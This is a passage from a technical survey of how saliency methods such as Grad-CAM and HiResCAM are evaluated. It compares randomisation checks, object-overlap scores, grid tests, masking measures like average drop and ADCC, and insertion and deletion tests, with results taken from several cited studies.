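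Grad-CAM responds to random weights because its global weights are averages of gradients that have passed through the head. A random head therefore produces a different mix of feature maps. Eigen-CAM would fail at the first stage, because it never uses the head and its map would stay the same. So the test can detect a serious defect, but it doesn't measure whether a highlight is in the right place. A method that computed the Grad-CAM map and then flipped it from left to right would pass whenever Grad-CAM does if the maps were compared by rank correlation, because flipping both maps leaves their correlation unchanged.

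Inception v3 also ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so averaging the gradients causes no error at its last convolutional layer. The ImageNet part of the study therefore couldn't have revealed the averaging error.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to using the test to rank methods. Their first reason is that noise scores well. SSIM contains the factor

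$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and only the constant remains in the numerator. For uniform noise between 0 and 1 and the usual constant of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.005, which counts as an almost complete change. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would pass easily. Vanilla gradients partly resemble noise, so their good results may owe something to this.

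The second reason is that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers are unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a VGG-16 and found that maps from LRP still highlighted the outline of a fish and not the surface of a lake. When they randomised a layer in a ResNet-34, even the class scores remained correlated with the original ones, because shortcut connections carry activations around the layer.

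They also found that the test gave different results from another common one. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the vanilla gradient under randomisation, but much better when the researchers covered parts of the image and compared the effect on the output with the map. Grad-CAM wasn't part of this comparison, but the argument about lower layers applies to it. Its feature maps stay the same until the randomisation reaches them, so we should expect some similarity between the Grad-CAM maps before and after.

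The choice of task also affects test results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the vanilla gradient both passed this modified test.

### Overlap with the object

Another common test compares the map with an outline of the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the highlight and the object share, divided by the total area that they cover between them. Draelos and Carin measured it on PASCAL VOC 2012, using the same modified networks as in their L2 test. IoU needs a map with only two values, so they chose the brightness threshold that worked best for each method, class and network. These are the mean scores in per cent, for all images and for five of the 20 classes:

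| Class | Grad-CAM, ResNet-34 variant | HiResCAM, ResNet-34 variant | Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 variant | HiResCAM, DenseNet-121 variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 31.8 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| Sofa | 36.3 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| Potted plant | 19.5 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| Person | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Airplane | 36.0 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 35.5 |
| Bird | 29.4 | 30.9 | 25.4 | 31.4 |

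Grad-CAM has the better overall score on both networks, even though HiResCAM gives the exact contributions on them. Grad-CAM's lead is small on the DenseNet variant, where HiResCAM does better on nine of the 20 classes. Grad-CAM does particularly well on sofas and potted plants, where its maps are closest to the contribution map by L2 distance. HiResCAM is level or ahead on airplanes and birds, where Grad-CAM's maps are furthest from the contribution map. Overlap with the object is evidently a poor guide to how far a map departs from the network's computation.

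Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet-34 variant, without saying which method made each map. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, and 42 people gave 3,750 answers in total. Workers chose Grad-CAM's highlight more often than HiResCAM's as smoother or rounder for all 20 classes, as bigger for 16 and as more focused on the object for 18. For airplanes, 60% chose Grad-CAM as more focused and 14% chose HiResCAM, although the two methods had the same IoU on this network. Workers may have judged Grad-CAM's highlights more focused because they were larger and rounder.

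A map that spreads too far can also have a better IoU than a faithful one. Suppose an object covers ten cells and the network recognises it from three of them. A faithful map highlights those three cells and has an IoU of 3/10, or 30%. A wider map that covers eight cells of the object and four of the background has an IoU of 8/14, or 57%. Classifiers often rely on small, distinctive parts of an object, so this situation is probably common.

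Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. A truthful map can have a low IoU, as with the classifier that recognised trains by their tracks. The right reference would be the regions the network used, which people can't draw by hand. They do accept IoU for judging the network, once the map has been proven faithful. A low score then means that the network relies on the background.

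Their argument is right for ordinary photographs, but a researcher can design images in which the background carries no information about the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes used the same range of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images. They could hardly have done that without using the shapes, so a map that highlights the background is probably wrong. Still, a network might need only one corner to recognise a triangle, and a map of that corner would overlap poorly with the whole shape.

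In medicine, overlap may be what the user cares about, because a radiologist who wants help finding a lesion needs the highlight to be on it. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on this task. Grad-CAM generally located findings better than the other six, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes, where one would expect a coarse grid to do badly.

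One measure for such comparisons is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map falls inside an expert's outline of the finding. *MedicalPatchNet* uses it on the same kind of X-ray data. Because the hit rate depends only on the brightest point, a highlight that spreads over half a lung still counts as a hit if its peak is inside the outline.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* measured how well Grad-CAM locates lesions. On 912 images, the Grad-CAM maps had a mean IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines, and the brightest point hit the lesion 91% of the time. The few lesions that the maps missed or barely highlighted were mostly faint or smaller than 3 mm. Three radiologists read the images without the maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but some of the gain may come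 from looking at the same scan twice.

These results measure the classifier and the map together. If a highlight misses the lesion, the network may have used something else, or the map may be wrong. A highlight that covers the lesion shows the user where it is, but not whether the network relied on it.

### Grids with disconnected images

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, designed a test that separates these possibilities. They joined four photographs into a 2 by 2 grid and controlled which of them could affect each class score. They used VGG11 and ResNet18, and chose only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Each method produced 2,000 maps per setting. The score for a map is the share of its positive values that falls on the right photograph:

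$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive attribution on photograph } i}{\text{positive attribution on the whole grid}}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

In the GridPG setting, the network processes the whole grid, and all four photographs can influence every score. This makes some apparent errors hard to interpret. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the score of the other, so a map that highlights both could be correct.

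In the DiFull setting, the researchers pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own head, so no other photograph can affect its class score. They also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to test whether a method highlights every instance of a class or only the one the network used.

Grad-CAM failed this test at its usual layer because it highlighted both instances. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM had the same problem. A method that gives both instances equal brightness and leaves the other two photographs blank scores 0.5. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate weight for each cell, avoided the error. Methods that multiply gradient by activation scored almost perfectly, since the gradient is zero in every disconnected photograph.

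For ResNet18, this is the failure that the algebra predicted for a pooling layer that averages only some of the cells. Unlike the masked VGG16, ResNet18 needed no retraining, and it extends the evidence to a modern pooling head. Nobody would normally build a classifier that keeps the photographs disconnected, so Rao and colleagues included a third setting, DiPart, in which each head pools only the cells over its own photograph but those cells can still receive some information from the neighbours. The results were very similar.

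DiFull detects the averaging error well but misses most errors from the coarse grid. Each photograph is 224 pixels wide, so a highlight 15 pixels out of place will usually stay within the right photograph. Rao and colleagues also note that their score can't show which parts of that photograph a map should highlight.

### How much of the advantage comes from the layer?

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient methods at the pixels. Grad-CAM has to explain only the head and benefits from that layer's high-level features, while the gradient methods have to explain the whole network. To make the comparison fair, Rao and colleagues applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

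On GridPG, the gradient methods did badly at the input, where their positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times activation did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very badly at early layers. So nearly all of its advantage on this test comes from being used at the last layer, not from how it combines gradients and activations.

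On ResNet18, much of this agreement follows from the algebra, because gradient times activation at the last convolutional layer is HiResCAM, which matches Grad-CAM on this network. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same values, because the gradient of a linear head is constant along the path. The similar results on VGG11 are more informative, because its several dense layers could have made the methods' maps quite different.

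Gradient times input at the pixel level also gets opposite results in the two settings, so one test is a poor guide to the other. It is nearly perfect on DiFull but close to a uniform map on GridPG. It never credits a photograph that can't affect the class score, but it gives little idea of which of four connected photographs supports the class.

### Masking the image

Masking tests change the image and record how the network responds. Selvaraju and colleagues used one in the original Grad-CAM paper. They covered each part of an image in turn, recorded how far the class score fell, and compared the resulting occlusion map with each method's explanation. Across 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

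This is some evidence that Grad-CAM highlights influential regions, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak. The comparison also favours smooth maps because the reference, an occlusion map, is smooth. Each of its values describes a whole patch, and neighbouring patches overlap. A pixel-level map therefore can't match it closely, even if every pixel is right.

A more common measure is average drop, which Qiu and colleagues used to compare layers. In its usual version, the researcher doesn't blur half of the image but multiplies the whole image $X$ by the map $L$, so that the image turns black wherever the map is dark. If $p$ is the class probability, the drop is

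$$\frac{\max\left(0,\; p(X) - p(X \odot L)\right)}{p(X)}$$

A related measure, average increase, is the share of images for which the probability rises after masking.

Average drop can't detect a false highlight in a region the network can't see. A map for the masked VGG16 might show an animal there at full brightness. Blanking that part of the map changes only pixels that have no effect on the output, so $p(X \odot L)$ and the score stay the same.

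Highlights that are too wide usually improve the score, because they leave more of the image intact. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), by Poppi and colleagues, shows this with an extreme method called Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0. The masked image is almost identical to the original, so the average drop is close to zero. The average increase is usually high, because it counts even a tiny rise in probability. Fake-CAM therefore gets nearly ideal scores on both measures, even though its map is the same for every network and image.

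To prevent this, Poppi and colleagues combined average drop with two other measures into a score called ADCC:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Average\ drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Complexity is the average brightness of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map that the same method computes from the masked image. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so the middle term becomes very large and the ADCC falls to nearly zero.

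A slightly less bright map defeats this score as well. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Its complexity is about 0.5. Its coherency is 1 if the method returns the same map every time. If the network still recognises the dimmed image without any loss of confidence, the ADCC is

$$3\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{1}\right)^{-1} = 0.75$$

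On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods, including Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM.

They then checked the measures against their synthetic shapes and against FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial birds with removable parts. Average drop had the lowest correlation with the reference scores on both datasets. ROAD did much better. It removes pixels in order of importance, first from the most important down and then from the least important up, and takes the difference in the network's confidence. HalfCAM scores badly on ROAD because almost all of its pixels are tied, which leaves no useful order for removing them. The group's combined score, ARCC, replaces average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula and had the highest correlation on the synthetic shapes. That result needs confirmation elsewhere, since the same group designed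 both the score and the dataset.

Researchers still use the older measures. *JAFAR* (2025), which proposes a way to enlarge feature maps, evaluates Grad-CAM maps from a vision transformer by average drop, average increase and ADCC. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* acknowledges the Fake-CAM result and calls for better measures, but ADCC is still one of its three main measures. Another, average drop in deletion, is calculated by blacking out the parts of the image that the map rates as important, so it penalises maps that miss evidence. Fake-CAM would do well on it too, because nearly the whole image would be blacked out.

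### Insertion and deletion

The insertion and deletion tests use pixels ranked by importance instead of a single mask. In the deletion test, the researcher removes the most important parts first and plots the class probability as more of the image disappears. A small area under the curve means the probability fell quickly, which is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important parts first, so a large area is better.

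Deletion can detect a highlight in a blind region. Suppose an image is divided into ten equal blocks, and two of them each supply half of the score. If a map ranks those two first, the score goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0, and the area under the curve is 0.10. If another map highlights two blind blocks as brightly as the two used ones, the test might remove used and blind blocks alternately, starting with a used one. The score then falls from 1 to 0.5, stays there for one step and falls to 0, which gives an area of 0.15. In practice, many other things also affect the area, so a researcher couldn't tell from the area alone that a false highlight had raised it.

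These tests can favour smooth maps for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. The top 5% of pixels in a speckled map are scattered over the image, and each usually has nearly the same colour as its neighbours. If the researcher removes these top pixels and fills the gaps from their surroundings, as ROAD does, the image hardly changes. The top 5% of a coarse map form a connected patch, perhaps a dog's face, which the surroundings can't restore. The speckled map therefore gets the worse score even if it correctly describes the effect of tiny changes. According to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023), insertion and deletion are also open to manipulation like that demonstrated by Fake-CAM.

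A comparison from 2026 shows how much the result depends on whether a method resembles the test. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divided ImageNet photographs into 64 regions and ranked the regions with several methods. These are the results for correctly classified images and an ordinary ResNet-101:

| Method | How it ranks regions | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
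|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | sensitivity to tiny changes | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| RISE | average score under random masks | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | tries the remaining regions and keeps the best | 0.841 | 0.130 |

The greedy search runs the network about 4,080 times per image. It does best because it looks directly for the order in which restoring regions raises the score. That order does describe how the network responds to masked images, but the comparison puts methods that measure something else at a disadvantage. It doesn't include Grad-CAM, and it left out related methods for this network, so it doesn't show where Grad-CAM would rank.

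RISE does much better than the vanilla gradient here, yet Rao and colleagues found that it did badly in all three of their grid settings. It gives equal credit to pixels that share a random mask, so an irrelevant photograph can gain credit from a relevant one. The two studies used different networks, but the contrast is a reason not to take a good insertion score as proof that every highlighted region mattered.

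### When a coarse map gives the better answer

Some of Grad-CAM's good results reflect real usefulness rather than artefacts of the tests. Many users have coarse questions, such as which of two animals in a photograph led to the label. A map of exact pixel gradients may be correct but useless for such a question. On GridPG, gradient methods applied at the input could barely identify the right photograph out of four, while Grad-CAM did well.

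Rao and colleagues also found that the pixel-level maps contained more coarse information than they appear to. They blurred the finished integrated gradients maps with a Gaussian filter and applied the GridPG test again. On VGG11, with a filter 257 pixels wide, the blurred maps did better than Grad-CAM at its last layer, even though they explained the whole network. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they largely agreed on which images were easy or hard. Two methods that work so differently are unlikely to agree this well by chance, which suggests that Grad-CAM's coarse picture often reflects something real about the network.

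The order of operations matters, however. Blurring a finished map adds up contributions that are already complete, so positive and negative values within a region cancel and leave roughly the region's net effect. Grad-CAM averages the gradients before multiplying them by the activations, which is why its map added up to only 2 in the first two-by-two example, where the score was 6. The benefits of a coarse map therefore don't justify averaging the gradients. HiResCAM uses the same grid and also gives a separate map for each class, without this error when the head is linear.

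Blurring improved integrated gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet18, but gradient times input only on VGG11. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, because it centres activations on zero and so makes the sign of each contribution hard to interpret. When they tested a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, the improvement disappeared there too. On a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM avoids that difficulty by starting at the last convolutional layer.
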